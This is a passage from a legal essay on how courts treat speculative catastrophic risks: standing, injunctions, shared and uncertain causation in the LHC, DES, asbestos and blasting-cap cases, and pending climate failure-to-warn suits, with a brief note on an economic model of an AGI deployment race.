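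*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) treated claims for damages differently from claims for a court order. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 argued that they had faced a risk that it would send theirs too. Justice Kavanaugh, again for a majority of five, held that this risk alone did not entitle them to damages. He compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who he thought had no reason to sue. But he accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may seek a court order to prevent it.

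Neither case set a minimum probability. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had considered actual figures in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), where an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The resulting increase in ultraviolet light would cause some skin cancers. Estimates of one person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges expected two to four of them to develop it. They held that this risk was enough for standing, although the group lost on other grounds. The same judges had earlier refused standing and then withdrawn that opinion.

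*NRDC* is less helpful to someone who fears a catastrophe than it looks on the numbers alone. If an event that would certainly kill her has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, her risk over eighty years is about 1 in 125, roughly 1,600 times the lower figure in *NRDC*. But skin cancers strike people more or less separately, so among half a million members somebody was almost certain to be hurt. A catastrophe strikes everyone or no one, so a group of half a million is no more likely to include a victim than a group of ten, and in most possible futures it includes none.

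The Supreme Court also made the group argument harder in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it refused to let an environmental organisation rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would be affected. The figures in *NRDC* came from the agency and from a party defending its rule, so nobody could accuse the challenger of inventing them. A claimant with a disputed estimate would have to defend it before relying on it.

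### Closing a landfill before it leaks

Once a claimant is properly in court, she has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction before the harm occurs. English lawyers call this a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a drastic one in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981).

SCA had state permits and buried toxic chemical waste in a landfill partly above an abandoned coal mine. The village feared that the mine would collapse and chemicals would escape through the broken ground into the water. One of the village's experts also thought that chemicals might mix and explode. SCA's experts considered the site safe. After a 104-day trial, the judge believed the village's evidence and ordered SCA to close the landfill, dig up the waste and take it away.

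The Supreme Court agreed that a judge need not wait for the poison to escape. It upheld the order because it thought serious harm was highly probable, a standard that is hard to meet when the feared catastrophe is unlikely. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but preferred a sliding scale like the one judges had applied to asbestos fibres in Lake Superior. Those judges were interpreting a statute, while he was writing about the law of nuisance, which protects land and the public from harmful activities.

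His approach is easier to justify for a warning than for a closure. SCA lost its whole site, so a mistake would have been expensive. A company wrongly ordered to tell its neighbours what it knows would only have to send a letter and might lose some customers, so a judge could reasonably accept weaker evidence before ordering a warning. The company could still object that the state was forcing it to take a side in a scientific dispute, an objection that succeeded against California's glyphosate warning. That objection would be weaker against an order to disclose test results without any conclusion about them.

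### The collider and the end of the world

The closest decided case on a speculative catastrophe began in Hawaii in March 2008. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) sets out the three disasters they feared. The collisions might produce a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert the Earth into the same matter. They might also create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which could start another runaway reaction.

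The two men admitted that scientists had competing theories about what would happen. The US government relied on a safety report by a group at CERN, the European organisation that built and ran the collider. The report found no basis for any concern.

Wagner and Sancho argued mainly that American agencies had helped build the collider without preparing an environmental impact statement, a study that federal law requires before a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. They also relied on European documents about precaution, which Judge Helen Gillmor rejected at the hearing because they were not part of American law. Wagner and Sancho did not claim that anyone had broken a duty to warn them.

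They had also sued CERN, but a Swiss diplomat wrote to the court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the complaint had been delivered. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, one of the men focused on American defendants because he did not know whether CERN would appear. That choice left them suing organisations that could not switch the machine off.

Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the stated construction cost of $5.84 billion, and had helped build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. She concluded that this was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action, and that she therefore had no jurisdiction. She did not decide whether the men had standing or whether the collider was safe. She called the scientific debate "extremely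 complex" and of concern to more than physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Physicists including two Nobel prize winners filed a brief arguing that his fear was speculative and that he had no injury particular to himself (Atlantic Legal Foundation, 2009). When the judges ruled in August 2010, the collider was already running at half its full energy (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

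Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) prints the whole decision, which is a few paragraphs long. The three judges held that Wagner lacked standing because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". At most, he had alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear was not an injury. They added that he would have lost even if he had shown an injury, because CERN controlled the collider. The government's failure to write a report would not cause the feared destruction of the Earth, and an order against the government would not affect CERN.

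A defendant that runs its own dangerous project in the United States could use only the first of these reasons, because an order against it might well prevent the harm and the defendant could not blame a foreign organisation for the decision to go ahead. The judges explained that reason least. They did not discuss Wagner's evidence or CERN's report, or mention any probability. So the decision does not establish how likely a catastrophe must be before the threat is credible, or whether a smaller chance is enough when everyone might die. The judges also did not consider negligence, or whether someone who creates such a risk must warn the people exposed to it. The decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

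The omission is understandable, because a judge has no easy way to test a theory about black holes. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson imagines a court with proper jurisdiction over the collider and suggests that a judge who cannot check the physics can still examine the people who did it. For example, she can ask whether their careers depend on the project and whether they have had to replace earlier safety arguments with new ones. The answers would not give her a probability, and people with an interest in a project may still be right about it. But lawyers routinely question witnesses about bias and changes of story, and CERN's own safety group wrote the report the government relied on.

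## When many firms contribute to one hazard

The United States paid about 9% of the cost of building the Large Hadron Collider, and Judge Gillmor thought this share too small to make the collider a major federal project. When several firms create a hazard together, each can similarly argue that its part of the danger was small, and that its warning would have changed nothing while the others kept quiet.

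The first argument is about duty and the second is about causation, so a firm can lose one and still win the other. In *Montgomery* the truck companies lost both, because each had helped block the road and either could probably have prevented the crash by sending someone to the top of the hill.

### Blasting caps without labels

In the 1950s American children kept finding blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite. In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), Judge Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York considered claims by two groups of injured children. One group, thirteen children hurt in twelve accidents across ten states, sued six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry, and their trade association. According to figures the claimants drew from industry records, the manufacturers knew of 86 to 137 accidents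 a year from 1955 to 1959.

The children complained that the caps had no warning on them. They said the companies had discussed labelling each cap, decided against it and lobbied against laws that would have required it. The companies replied that they had given warnings in other ways, such as notices in the packaging, and that labelling individual caps might not have been feasible. They also said they owed the children no duty, because the children were neither customers nor intended users.

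Weinstein rejected this last point as a reason to dismiss the case. A manufacturer that knows children keep finding its product has to take them into account, even if it makes the product for quarries and mines. He postponed the final decision on duty until he had evidence about the cost of labels. But this part of his reasoning depended on what each company knew about the danger, not on which company had made which cap.

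When several firms share a danger, each still has a full duty to warn. Weinstein cited a 1909 Virginia case in which an employer and a contractor both had to warn a worker about blasting. If each could have left the warning to the other, the worker might have received none.

The children's bigger problem was that an exploding cap often destroyed the markings that identified its maker. Weinstein's solution was "joint control of risk", under which companies that control a danger together may be responsible for it as a group. He relied partly on old racing cases. In an 1896 New York case, two men raced their horses in a crowded street and one had a collision. The other was liable too, because the race had created the danger.

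The children could prove joint control by showing that the companies had agreed not to label the caps, or had behaved so similarly that a court could infer an agreement. They might even succeed by showing that the companies had independently followed the same industry custom. This last option is the broadest because it doesn't require the companies to have discussed the custom.

Even with joint control, the children had to show that one of the six had probably made each cap, that every company had breached a duty to them, and that the breaches were similar and happened at about the same time. Each company could then avoid liability by proving that it had not made the cap. Weinstein also warned that an approach fair to five or ten producers might be "manifestly unreasonable" for an industry of thousands.

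Weinstein's decision only allowed the case to continue, so it did not establish that the companies were liable. In the second group, three families knew which company had made the cap that injured their children. He dismissed their claims against the other company because they did not need joint control to identify a defendant.

Eight years later, the Supreme Court of California limited the idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The case concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in their daughters years later. Justice Mosk refused to treat the manufacturers as a group because there were about 200 of them, they had not handed safety decisions to a trade association, and the Food and Drug Administration closely controlled their testing and labels.

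Mosk also distinguished imitation from agreement. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but businesses do this all the time. If that were enough for liability, he reasoned, almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its whole industry. On his view, five firms that independently say nothing about a danger do not jointly control it, so a claimant would need to show something more, such as an agreement to keep quiet.

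### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

Even if every firm owed a warning, the but-for test can let all of them escape liability. This can happen when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two campers carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a cabin that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the cabin would have burned without his fire.

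When several acts contribute to one harm, Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) treats each act as a cause if it would have been enough by itself. The official commentary extends the rule to acts that are enough only in combination. If three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, each of them is a cause even if any two could have done it. Section 36 excuses someone whose contribution to such a combination was trivial, though it sets no percentage for what counts as trivial. It does not excuse a small contribution that was necessary for the harm.

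In other cases, only one party caused the harm, but nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable for all his damages unless one could show that he had not fired the shot. Without this rule, each could have blamed the other, and the injured man would have recovered nothing.

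Judith Sindell faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. She had had a malignant tumour removed, and she could not find out who had made the DES her mother took a generation earlier. There were about 200 possible makers, and only five were involved in her appeal. It was quite likely that none of the five was responsible, so Mosk thought it unfair to apply *Summers* as it stood.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed Judith Sindell to proceed if she sued companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court confirmed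 that no manufacturer had to pay more than its own share.

Justice Richardson, who later wrote the opinion in *Finn*, dissented with two colleagues, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's illness. Mosk answered that each company would pay about as much in total as the harm its own DES had caused. A company with 10% of the market would pay a tenth of every claim instead of paying in full for the roughly one in ten claims its DES had caused, and over hundreds of cases the totals would be similar.

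That answer is weaker for a catastrophe that happens only once, because the errors cannot even out over later cases. Four of five firms might pay for a disaster that only the fifth caused. The rule would still give each firm the right incentive beforehand, since paying 20% of the loss for certain costs as much on average as a 20% chance of paying all of it. But after the disaster, the rule is harder to defend as a way to make the party that did the damage compensate the victims.

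### Asbestos from several employers

English courts faced the problem in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos. A worker might inhale asbestos at several jobs and fall ill thirty or more years later. The more he inhaled, the greater his risk, but doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started the cancer. Under the but-for test, a worker with several negligent employers could lose against all of them.

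The House of Lords made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), allowing a worker to recover from any employer that had negligently and materially increased his risk of the disease. Lord Bingham admitted that this might be unfair to an employer that had not caused the illness, but he thought it worse to leave the worker with nothing. He also pointed out that an employer could otherwise gain complete immunity from such claims by hiring only people whom previous employers had exposed to too much asbestos.

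*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. The House of Lords decided this in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another and for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The Lords held that the *Fairchild* exception applied even though he was partly responsible for his own exposure, but that each employer had to pay only in proportion to the risk it had created.

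Lord Hoffmann compared risk to raffle tickets. Someone who buys a whole book has a separate and larger chance of winning than someone who buys one ticket, and a court can divide responsibility in the same way. He thought it fair to make a company pay for an entire harm that it had certainly helped to cause, but not for one that it only might have caused.

The choice matters most when some defendants cannot pay. Another worker in the same appeals, Mr Patterson, had four employers. Two of those employers, which accounted for 83% of his exposure time, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. Under Hoffmann's approach, his family could expect to recover only about a sixth of his losses.

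Parliament reversed the result in *Barker* for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, any liable employer must pay for all the damage and may then claim a contribution from the others. The *Compensation Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) explain that Parliament acted because *Barker* would have forced dying people and their families to trace every employer and bear the loss for any that had no money.

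Parliament did not change the rule for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who had lung cancer after six employers exposed him to asbestos. The court extended the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer but made each defendant pay only for its share of the risk. At Work Partnership reported that the claimant could therefore recover only part of the damages.

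A contributor can be liable under these rules even if its share is small. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Greif had added only 18% to the asbestos that Enid Costello would have breathed in from the general atmosphere. Greif argued that Costello's daughter had to prove the company had more than doubled the risk of mesothelioma, because only then was its asbestos more likely than not to have caused the disease. The judges did not require such proof for mesothelioma and upheld the award against Greif.

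All these workers had already fallen ill. Hoffmann described the damage in *Barker* as the creation of a risk, but he was writing about a risk that had led to the disease, so his description does not help a healthy person who has only been put in danger. A year later, in the case about scarred lungs, the House of Lords confirmed that workers could not recover damages for the risk of future illness alone.

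### Different causes and unidentified makers

The exception works only if the possible causes are alike. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave too much oxygen to a baby born three months early, who became blind. The oxygen could have caused the blindness, but so could any of four conditions that affect premature babies. The House of Lords refused to assume that the hospital's mistake had caused it, because the mistake had only added another possible cause.

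In *Fairchild*, Hoffmann had doubted this distinction, asking why it should matter that two kinds of dust were different if each could cause the same cancer. He changed his mind in *Barker*. He wrote that the two dusts might count as the same cause if they worked in the same way, but that he would not apply the exception to a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

This is a serious limit for a claimant who fears a vaguely described catastrophe. If several firms run the same kind of plant and one explodes, their contributions are clearly alike. If the disaster could equally have come from a plant, an earthquake or sabotage, the claimant's position is closer to that of the baby in *Wilsher*, and she would first have to show that one of the plants was probably responsible.

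American federal courts may stop a claim even earlier, when they decide whether the plaintiff has standing to sue. Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter for more than forty years, had used foams containing PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Tests found five PFAS in his blood. He was not ill, but he sued ten companies and asked for a panel of scientists to study the health effects. A trial judge let him represent about 11.8 million people in Ohio.

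In *Kevin Hardwick v. 3M Co* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended the case. Judge Kethledge held that Hardwick had to trace his injury to each company separately, but he had accused the "Defendants" collectively. He had not alleged that any of the ten companies made any of the five chemicals in his blood, or explained how their products might have reached him.

His lawyers asked for a rehearing. *Petition for Panel Rehearing* (2023) describes ten people poisoning a town well with the same poison. It argues that common sense would let the victims sue all ten, but that under Kethledge's approach the victims' chances of succeeding would fall as more people took part.

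The argument works for the well because everyone knows that all ten people poisoned it, but Hardwick had not shown that these ten companies contributed to the hazard. His case therefore does not prevent suits against firms whose contributions are known, but it makes it risky to sue an industry before finding out what each firm did.

### Five firms and one depot

A simple example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose five firms keep explosives in one depot beside a town. Each firm's stock has a 0.2% chance of catching fire in any year, and any fire would blow up the whole depot. The yearly risk is therefore about 1%. (It is slightly less, because two stocks might catch fire in the same year.)

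No firm warns the town. The depot then explodes and kills a woman who lived nearby, and her family's loss is $10 million. Investigators know that one of the five stocks caught fire first, but they cannot tell which.

There is a 20% chance that any particular firm's stock started the fire, and an 80% chance that the depot would have exploded without that firm. Each firm had raised the risk from 0.8% to 1%, an increase of only a quarter. If the family has to prove whose stock was responsible, the results are as follows:

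| Rule | What each firm pays | What the family receives | If two firms are bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | $2 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Joint liability | Up to $10 million, with a right to contribution | $10 million | $10 million |

The but-for result is the hardest to accept, because one of the five certainly started the fire. *Summers* would support joint liability here, since all the possible culprits are in court and their conduct was similar. In an old New York case cited in *Hall*, the owner and the tenant of a powder house and the buyer of the powder were all liable for an explosion. But if 10,000 people died, the total loss at the same rate would be $100 billion, and joint liability would be worth little unless some of the firms could pay that much.

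The table shows who caused the explosion. A failure-to-warn claim also concerns whose silence kept the woman in the town, and those may not be the same firms. Suppose she would have moved away after a single credible warning about the depot. Any one of the firms could have saved her by giving that warning, so each firm's silence was a but-for cause of her death.

A firm could object that it had to warn only about its own stock, and that another firm's stock may have killed her. This objection is reasonable if the stocks are miles apart, but much weaker if they are in one building, because a warning about either would have given her the same reason to leave. In *Montgomery*, National Convoy was liable even though the other company's truck was blocking the plaintiff's lane.

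The firms would have a better defence if she would have left only after two warnings. Each could then say that she would have stayed even if it had warned her. The reasoning behind section 27 suggests that they should not all escape liability, since their silences together kept her there. It is unclear how far courts would extend that reasoning from fires to failures to warn. In *Sindell*, Mosk doubted that companies could be liable for encouraging one another to do nothing, though he was considering a different doctrine.

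### When the others have already warned

Now suppose four of the firms wrote to everyone in the town before the explosion, saying that the depot had about a 1% chance of blowing up each year. The fifth firm said nothing. If its stock was just like the others', a letter from it would have repeated what the residents already knew. Anyone who stayed after four letters would almost certainly have stayed after five, so the firm's silence did not cause the deaths.

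The result would be different if the fifth firm's inspectors had found, unknown to the other firms, that its explosives were decaying and had a 3% chance of catching fire each year. The true risk from the depot would then have been about 3.8%, nearly four times the figure in the letters. A family willing to live with a 1% risk but not a 2% risk would have left if the firm had disclosed the finding.

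That knowledge also changes the dispute about the explosion, because the fifth firm's stock now accounts for about 79% of the total risk and so probably started the fire. The family can therefore satisfy the but-for test against that firm without relying on *Summers*, *Sindell* or *Fairchild*.

It therefore matters whether many firms share a hazard or one firm has private knowledge of its own product. Every company in *Sindell* sold DES made to the same formula, so any one of them could have warned women about the dangers of all of it. If one company had sold a contaminated batch, only that company might have known, and it could not have relied on its competitors' general warnings about DES.

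This distinction also affects how useful it is to require every firm to warn. For a shared hazard, the first clear warning provides most of the benefit, so the firms could reasonably pay for one joint notice. Private knowledge is different because a joint notice cannot include a fact that one firm has kept to itself.

Still, a firm should not be able to stay silent just because it expects another to speak. If all five do that, nobody warns the town. It may be hard to say which of fifty strangers should have helped a drowning man, but these firms created the danger by putting the explosives there. If each firm has a duty to warn, each has a reason to check that the joint notice has gone out.

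### If a rival would have done it anyway

A firm may say that it made no difference because a rival would have taken its place. If the fifth firm had kept its explosives elsewhere, another company would have rented the space, and the town would have been in the same danger. *Tindall* seems to help the firm, because the comparison there is with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity.

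But the firm's breach was its failure to warn, so the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if it had stored the explosives and told the residents. If the warning would have led them to leave, it doesn't matter that a rival was eager to store the explosives instead.

The defence is stronger against a claim that the firm should never have used the depot. Under Hand's formula, staying away has little benefit if a rival immediately moves in. Even then, the firm would have to prove what the rival would have done. If there was a 70% chance that a rival would have brought in an identical stock, the firm still added 0.06 percentage points to the yearly risk on average. If the rival would have arrived two years later, the firm's staying away would have given the town two years of lower risk.

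A rival that acted also differs from one that only might have. When two campers' fires burn down a cabin, section 27 makes both campers liable, although each can say the other's fire would have burned it down anyway. It would be strange to treat a camper more generously when there was no second fire and he only thinks somebody would have lit one.

Bingham's point about immunity applies here too. A firm should not escape liability by choosing a business in which others are willing to create the same danger, just as an employer should not escape it by choosing workers whom others had already endangered. If the excuse worked for one competitor, it would work for all of them, and the law would have the least effect in the industries with the most competition.

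An economic model gives courts another reason to be wary of the excuse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors racing to deploy a technology, such as artificial general intelligence, that would bring the winner an enormous prize but might cause a disaster harming both. Because each competitor suffers the disaster whichever of them deploys first, the harm cancels out when it decides whether to go first, and a worse disaster does not make either of them wait.

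Liability can change the decision because it falls only on the competitor that deploys. In Tan's model, the race becomes safe once that liability equals the two competitors' combined losses from the disaster. If a court accepted as a defence that the rival was ready to deploy, it would remove the only cost a competitor avoids by not deploying.

The model assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the winner expects to pay. The second assumption is doubtful if the disaster might destroy the courts or bankrupt the winner. Tan replies that the threat of liability can still discourage careless deployment, because the same failures could cause smaller disasters after which somebody could still sue. The threat deters firms only if they think a smaller disaster is likely enough to worry about.

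## Climate suits over failure to warn

In February 2026, American state, tribal and local governments had more than thirty climate suits pending against energy companies, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026). In some, the governments argue that the companies knew for decades how burning their fuels would affect the climate and should have warned the public. These suits are the closest pending test of whether many firms can owe the public a warning about a hazard they created together.

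### What the companies allegedly knew

Honolulu sued a group of oil and gas companies in March 2020, and its water board later joined the suit. In *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP*, Chief Justice Recktenwald (2023) recounts the plaintiffs' allegations, which they have not yet had to prove. In the 1950s, scientists began warning the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that fossil fuels were raising the level of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1965, a committee advising President Johnson warned that global warming could be catastrophic, and the association's president passed this on to industry leaders at their annual meeting. By the 1980s, many of the companies had their own climate researchers, who checked one another's findings through the association.

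Honolulu alleges that the companies changed course around 1990, when governments started discussing limits on emissions. The city says they ran misleading advertisements and paid scientists with fringe opinions to create a false impression that experts disagreed. They also allegedly funded groups that denied climate change, with ExxonMobil alone spending almost $31 million. During the same period, the city says, the companies were raising their offshore platforms to allow for higher seas.

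The allegation about the platforms may be the most damaging. A careful company might pay for a cheap precaution against a danger it thought unlikely, but after doing so it would struggle to persuade a jury that it thought the danger imaginary. The drug company in *Finn*, by contrast, had one ambiguous report about one child.

The companies can reply that the danger was no secret, since the 1965 warning came from the government's own advisers. Staying silent about something everybody knows does little harm. Honolulu answers that the silence mattered because the companies spent decades persuading people not to believe in the danger. The city is therefore suing over deception as well as silence.

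### What a warning would have changed

Honolulu could not have avoided a rising sea just by being warned, the way Montgomery's chauffeur could have stopped his car at a signal from the top of the hill. The warning the city says the companies owed would have gone mainly to people who buy fuel. The city argues that the companies' deception led people to burn more fuel, which added to emissions, made the climate more dangerous and damaged its roads, drains and beach parks. The companies answer that global warming comes from billions of daily choices by governments, firms and individuals over more than a century.

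Baltimore brought a similar suit in 2018, and Anne Arundel County and Annapolis followed in 2021. They argued that the companies should have warned local governments, consumers, the public and public officials. The Supreme Court of Maryland ruled against them in *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C.* (2026). Justice Booth wrote the court's opinion, and Justice Gould agreed but wrote separately about causation.

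Gould distinguished two kinds of deception in the governments' complaints. One was aimed at customers, such as BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum", which it used while investing very little outside fossil fuels. The other was aimed at politicians and regulators, and allegedly prevented stricter limits on emissions. He thought a jury calculating damages would mostly be guessing, because it would have to decide what laws Congress would have passed if the companies had been honest, what federal regulators would have required, and how much the world would have emitted as a result. It would then have to decide how consumers would have behaved and how much less damage Baltimore would have suffered.

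An example shows why the two kinds of deception matter. Suppose a city sues companies that supplied the fuel for 10% of the world's emissions. Honest warnings would have led their customers to buy 5% less, but the resulting drop in prices would have led other people to burn half of the fuel saved. World emissions would then have been 0.25% lower. If the city has $1 billion of climate damage, and damage rises in proportion to emissions, the companies' silence cost it $2.5 million. The damage from all the emissions of the companies' fuel would be $100 million.

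A failure-to-warn claim supports only the smaller figure under the but-for test, because the companies would have sold most of the fuel even if they had given a warning. Honolulu alleges that their conduct was a "substantial factor" in global warming, which is easier to prove about selling the fuel than about failing to warn. The city's largest possible loss is also the hardest to prove, because it assumes that a warning would have led to strict laws thirty years ago, and Gould thought a jury could not reconstruct that history.

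His objection is a better reason to award little than to dismiss the case. Juries often have to estimate what would have happened, and evidence such as how smokers responded to health warnings might help them estimate how drivers would have responded. They have much less evidence for estimating how Congress would have voted.

### Hawaii and Colorado against Maryland

The highest courts of three states have now ruled on suits of this kind:

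| State | Did the claimants allege a failure to warn? | Does federal law bar the suit? | Did the companies have a duty to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2023 | Yes | No | Not decided |
| Colorado, 2025 | Not as a separate claim | No | Not decided |
| Maryland, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The case that reached the US Supreme Court began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and three Suncor companies for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy. The two governments want money for fighting wildfires, repairing flood damage and coping with drought. They accuse the companies of hiding the dangers of their products, but they use this accusation to support their other claims. In *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two to let the suit continue, without expressing an opinion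 on whether Boulder should win.

The three courts disagreed mainly about preemption. American judges once applied federal rules of their own making, rather than state law, to pollution that crossed state lines. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had replaced those rules for carbon dioxide from power plants. The Colorado Supreme Court reasoned that because the rules no longer exist, only the Act itself could block a state claim, and it concluded that the Act did not. Unlike the pesticide statute in *Durnell*, the Act has no clause that expressly bars such claims, as Boulder's trial judge had pointed out.

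Booth thought the old federal rules had shown that state law never governed pollution from outside the state, so replacing those rules with a statute did not give the states a new power. On her reading, the Clean Air Act allows claims only under the law of the state where the pollution comes from, and greenhouse gases cannot be traced to any one source. She added that judges should leave emissions in foreign countries to Congress and the president.

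Justice Killough, who dissented on this point, disputed the premise that the suits are about emissions. Killough said they were about deceptive marketing, which states have always regulated and the Act never mentions. A company could obey a duty to warn without selling less oil, as Honolulu's trial judge had also observed. Killough accused the majority of relying on the companies' description of the case rather than the claims the governments had brought.

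He is persuasive about what the duty would require, but less so about damages. A misleading advertisement could damage Baltimore's drains only by adding to emissions, most of which come from other states and countries. The governments must prove that link to show causation, and the companies use the same link to argue for preemption. This problem is specific to a hazard that the federal government already regulates, though it has been regulating less. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and Killough complained that, after the Maryland decision, nobody would be left to deal with the problem there.

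### A duty to warn the entire human race

Preemption was enough to defeat the Maryland claims, but Booth also held that they would have failed under state law. In Maryland, a failure-to-warn claim requires a duty to warn, whether it is based on negligence or strict liability, and she found none. Foreseeable harm alone does not create that duty, because the defendant's conduct must also have a close or direct effect on the injured person.

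Booth relied on three earlier Maryland cases. In the first, the manufacturer of a combination of insulin medicines owed no duty to a motorist killed when a driver taking them had an episode at the wheel. In the second, an employer owed no duty to the wife of a laboratory worker who caught HIV at work and passed it to her. In the third, a gun dealer owed the public no duty to keep criminals from stealing its guns and using them. Each time, the court had refused to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people. Booth concluded that the governments wanted "a duty to warn the entire human race", which would stretch tort law "beyond any manageable bounds".

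The justices were more divided on this point than her wording suggests. Four of the seven joined that part of the opinion. Chief Justice Fader did not, because preemption had already settled the case and he saw no reason to define the limits of state law before a case required it. Justice Watts thought federal law did not bar the claims, but she agreed that Maryland law did not recognise any of them. Only Justice Killough would have let the negligent failure-to-warn claims continue, to the extent they were local, and he also rejected a duty to warn every fuel user worldwide.

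The people who would receive a warning can be different from the people it would protect, but Booth's phrase combines the two groups. In the insulin case, the manufacturer would have had to warn only its own patients or their doctors, and a warning to the driver might have saved the other motorist. Similarly, an oil company could reach a definite group of customers by putting a notice on every petrol pump in Maryland.

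This is roughly the local duty that Killough wanted, and it answers the complaint that the duty has no limits. But it makes causation much harder to prove. Warning only drivers in Maryland would reduce only their emissions, which would make almost no difference to the sea level at Baltimore. To have a real effect, a warning would have to reach fuel buyers across the world, and every justice who discussed a duty that broad rejected it. A claimant could try to show that a local warning would have led to wider action, but that would again raise Gould's objection about guessing at politics.

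The ruling on duty may stand even if the US Supreme Court decides that federal law does not preempt these suits, because the Maryland governments also lost under state law, which federal judges do not normally review. Other states can reach a different conclusion about duty. West Virginia, for example, let strangers on the highway sue the railway that had exhausted LeMaster, although the railway could not have identified them beforehand.

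### Suncor in the US Supreme Court

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, a Colorado case about whether federal law bars state-law claims for injuries caused by the effect of greenhouse gases on the global climate. The justices added the question of whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case yet. Neither question is whether an oil company has a duty to warn. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* notes that this is the first time the Court will consider whether federal law bars climate damages suits.

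At the hearing on October 5, 2026, the companies' lawyer argued that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its law to conduct beyond its borders, even if it causes harm inside the state. Drugmand reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026) that several justices were sceptical. Justice Kagan asked what text or precedent supported this argument. Chief Justice Roberts said that people often sue in their own state over conduct elsewhere.

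The justices may have been more receptive to the companies' narrower argument, that the Clean Air Act blocks the claims. Justice Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from outside their borders. Boulder's lawyer said the case was about producers' deception, not regulating emissions. Justice Kagan pointed out that Boulder's theory of injury seemed to depend on excessive emissions, though she had also compared its deception claims to those against tobacco and opioid manufacturers.

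Justices on both sides worried about the jurisdiction problem. The Supreme Court normally reviews a state case only after the state courts have finished with it, and Boulder's case has not reached trial. Justice Sotomayor asked how the companies were being harmed at this stage. Their lawyer conceded that the only harm was the continuing cost of defending the suit, but said companies facing dozens of such suits needed an answer now.

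The case was still undecided on October 26, when Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026) appeared. If the justices find that they lack jurisdiction, Boulder can continue in Colorado. A tie, which is possible if one justice sits out, would also leave the Colorado ruling in place. If Boulder wins on preemption, the state courts will have to decide whether its claims have merit. If the companies win, most claims like Boulder's will probably end without a ruling on what the companies should have told the public. No likely result would establish a duty to warn, and only a victory for the companies would make the question largely irrelevant to climate change.

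### One death in a heat wave

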